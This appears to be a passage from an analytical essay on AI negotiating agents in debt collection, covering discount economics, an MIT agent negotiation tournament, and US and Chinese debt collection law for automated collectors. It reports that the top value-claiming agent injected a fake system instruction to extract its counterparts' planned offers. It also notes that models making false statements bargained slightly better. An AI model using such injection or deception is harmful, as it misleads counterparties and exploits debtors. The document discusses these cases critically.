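Extending the plan from 12 months to 18 brings the lender no extra money. If the lender values money at 1% a month, the delay costs it about 480 yuan. The debtor gains less than the table suggests, because after 18 months he would have 9,600 yuan under either plan. The longer plan mainly gives him more cash in reserve until then. That reserve could also help the lender, since an unexpected bill of 3,000 yuan in month 11 would leave the debtor unable to keep up payments on the 12-month plan but not the 18-month one.

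### When a discount pays for itself

A discount increases what the lender recovers only if it leads enough extra debtors to finish their plans. The share of the debt that the lender can expect to recover is

*P* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *P*) × *f*,

where *P* is the probability that the debtor finishes, *d* is the discount and *f* is the share of the debt that a debtor pays before a plan fails.

Suppose 80% of debtors would finish their repayment plans without a discount and the rest would pay half of what they owe. The lender would expect to recover 90%. With a 10% discount it would recover 90% even if every debtor finished, so the discount can't make it any money. If failed plans brought in nothing, the lender would expect only 80% without the discount, and the discount would increase recovery if more than 89% of debtors finished. Wang and colleagues count every failed plan as zero recovery,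 which makes leniency look more profitable than it would be for a lender that keeps the instalments already paid.

When debtors would have paid anyway, a discount only transfers money to them. This seems to have happened with Llama-3-8B in the debt benchmark, since the two professionals offered much smaller discounts and their plans also all succeeded.

### Whose loss counts?

In a transfer, the firm that a negotiator represents loses the same amount that the other side gains. Anyone who says the negotiator conceded "too much" is therefore taking the firm's side.

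An agent has a good reason to concede less: the firm hired it, and it has no right to be generous with the firm's money. The firm may not find out if the agent concedes too much, just as the employees in *Project Deal* barely noticed that a weaker model had got them worse prices.

Firmness can also be fairer to other debtors. If a collector gives discounts to whoever argues hardest, those who pay quietly get worse terms than those who threaten and complain. *金融黑灰产治理调研报告*, a report by 肖, 雷 and colleagues on abuses in Chinese consumer lending, describes paid agents who file complaints to help debtors resist collection, and borrowers who deliberately avoid repaying. One of its publishers, Z-Bank, is a lender with an interest in the subject, but a collector that yields to pressure would reward both practices. A high rate of refusals also doesn't prove that a negotiator is too firm. The Bayesian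 agents that Qian and colleagues tested did best in the chip-trading game despite many refusals.

The case for restraint is strongest when the other side is vulnerable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that automated debt collection could put "undue pressure" on vulnerable people. A collector that can't see a debtor's accounts will sometimes be firm with someone who has no money, and the debtor can't take the debt to a more reasonable lender.

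Conceding less can also harm other people. Xinmin Weekly (2026) reports a complaint from Yang, a Chinese borrower who had told his lender he was in difficulty and had stayed in contact. When the collectors couldn't reach him by phone one day, they rang his elderly mother the next. The call frightened her so badly that he sent for an ambulance, although doctors found her unharmed. Honest competitors can suffer too. NCLC (2025), an American consumer-law organisation, argued that reducing federal supervision of debt collectors would expose law-abiding firms to unfair competition.

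No formula can settle how much each of these interests should count. Wang and colleagues chose to give the creditor four times the debtor's weight in their combined index. A more defensible approach is to let the principal set the goals and let the law protect people who never hired the agent. The principal's goals may well include leniency. Hua Xia Bank's policy, for example, is to negotiate repayment plans with customers in temporary difficulty and change the terms of some loans (华夏银行, 2026).

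### A tournament for negotiating agents

Tough negotiators also make fewer deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent faced every other agent in three negotiations: the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The first analysis covered 253 participants and about 120,000 negotiations, with GPT-4o-mini running every agent. The journal version, published in 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

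The researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest, then compared the scores with the results.

| Result | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Talks ending in a deal | More | No clear difference |
| Own gain in the deals they made | Lower | Higher |
| Joint gain in the deals they made* | No clear difference | Lower |
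| Own gain over all talks* | Higher | No clear difference |

*Negotiations with several terms.

Warm agents got worse terms per deal, but when there were several terms to trade, they closed enough extra deals to gain more overall. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report the same overall gain for the chair negotiation, which was only about price.

One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use whatever it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value.

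These results are a reason not to simply tell a soft negotiator to be tougher. An agent can be friendly and still hold its price, because conceding means changing the terms. The overall winner was instructed to work out its priorities, its walk-away point and the other side's likely aims before making an offer. It was not designed to be especially harsh or generous. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than about 93% of the other agents.

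The agent that claimed the most value tricked the other side into revealing its planned offers, from its opening to its best and final one, by sending what looked like a system instruction to list them. It then used that knowledge to bargain. The other agents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. A poor rating wouldn't matter much in a single sale, but it could in a supply contract renewed every year.

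The competition can't show that warmth caused the extra deals, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and it sold at its limit in the house-price experiment. The overall ranking also favoured pleasant agents, because it counted the impression an agent left on its counterpart.

Debtors may also be an exception. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating despite harsh treatment. Even so, harshness made little difference to the creditor's score in the debt benchmark. The score was 0.770 with Wang and colleagues' strict instructions, which stressed legal consequences, and 0.779 with their motivational ones.

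### What the law already forbids

Because market pressure protects debtors poorly, governments restrict what collectors may do. In the United States, the main federal law is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977. It forbids harassment, false or misleading statements, and threats of action that the collector can't legally take or doesn't intend to take. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) carries out the Act through detailed rules called Regulation F. The regulation's opening section, *Authority, purpose, and coverage*, lists eliminating abusive collection practices as one of its purposes.

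China's banking regulator (银保监会) set the main rules for banks and other regulated lenders in its 2022 consumer protection measures, *银行保险机构消费者权益保护管理办法*, in force since March 2023. Article 41 bars lenders and the agencies they hire from posing as government or court officials, and from using violence, intimidation or fraud to collect debts. In January 2026 the China Banking Association added more specific guidelines for consumer loans, which are industry self-regulation, not law. KPMG's *金融监管合规参要* (2026) summarises them.

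| Subject | United States | China (industry guidelines) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Collectors must assume that calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. are inconvenient | No collection from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. without consent |
| Frequency | More than seven calls in seven days about one debt is presumed excessive | No more than about six unanswered attempts per number per day |
| Other people | Collectors generally can't discuss the debt with them | No collecting from unrelated people, but collectors may ask them to pass on a message if they can't reach the debtor |

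Under the Chinese guidelines, a collector who fails to reach a debtor in three consecutive calls may contact someone else the next day. Yang's lender gave a similar reason for calling his mother, so a collector can follow the guidelines on timing and still harm a bystander.

### Do the rules reach automated collectors?

In the United States, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act applies to the software if the firm using it counts as a debt collector, because the Act has no exemption for machines. Arndt (2026) notes in *How Regulation F Continues to Shape Digital Debt Collection Communications* that the regulation also covers email and text messages. AI Standard of Care, a website with no named author, quotes the CFPB as expecting collectors to comply "regardless of the type of tools used". Collectors that use an outside service still have this duty. According to Mondaq, the CFPB's latest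 annual report on the Act criticised service providers that called or texted debtors without disclosing that the message came from a debt collector.

The federal Act has a large gap, however. It mainly covers firms that collect debts for others, so a lender that uses its own model to collect its own loans, in its own name, will usually fall outside it. Other consumer-protection laws still apply to the lender. New York City has written a rule that also covers original lenders, but the city has delayed it until January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *New York City releases debt collection rule FAQs* (2026). Enforcement is also uneven. Goodwin's *Debt Collection and Debt Settlement* (2026) describes how state authorities stepped in after the CFPB reduced its activity in 2025.

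China's Article 41 applies directly to lenders and does not distinguish between human and automated collectors. Hua Xia Bank lists calls by "intelligent robots" among its collection methods, and its limits on hours and frequency apply to all of its collection.

The country's financial regulator went further in June 2026 with guidance on AI in banking and insurance, *国家金融监督管理总局发布 《关于银行业保险业人工智能安全开发应用的指导意见》* (2026). The guidance classes generative AI as high-risk when its use directly affects customers' interests or the making of a financial contract. The institution's risk committee must approve such a system, and people must be able to supervise it and step in. People must also review key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a material financial effect. The guidance doesn't mention debt collection, but a model that negotiates repayment plans appears to qualify as high-risk.

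### A threat costs the lender nothing

Suppose a debtor asks for a discount, and the communicating agent drafts a reply that refuses and warns him that the police will come to his workplace unless he pays tonight. A judging agent that checks only whether the lender is giving too much away would approve the draft because it concedes nothing, even though the threat would be illegal in both countries if a covered collector sent it.

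MADeN's judge also considers the debtor's circumstances, but none of the prompts for its three agents includes a legal check. The collector is instructed to use "a balance of pressure and empathy" but isn't told which kinds of pressure are unlawful. A judge that considered only the lender's results might favour deception, since models that made more false statements in *PieArena* tended to do slightly better.

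A lender could add the legal rules to the judge's prompt, but the judge would still lack some of the facts it needs. It reads the latest round of one conversation, so it can't tell whether this is the collector's seventh call of the day. An ordinary program with access to the call records can check this, and KPMG recommends that banks block calls automatically during the forbidden hours and after six attempts.

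Threats of legal action are harder to check. In the United States, a collector may warn a debtor about a lawsuit only if it intends to sue, so the same sentence could be lawful for one debtor and unlawful for another. The judge would need to know the lender's plans to tell the difference.
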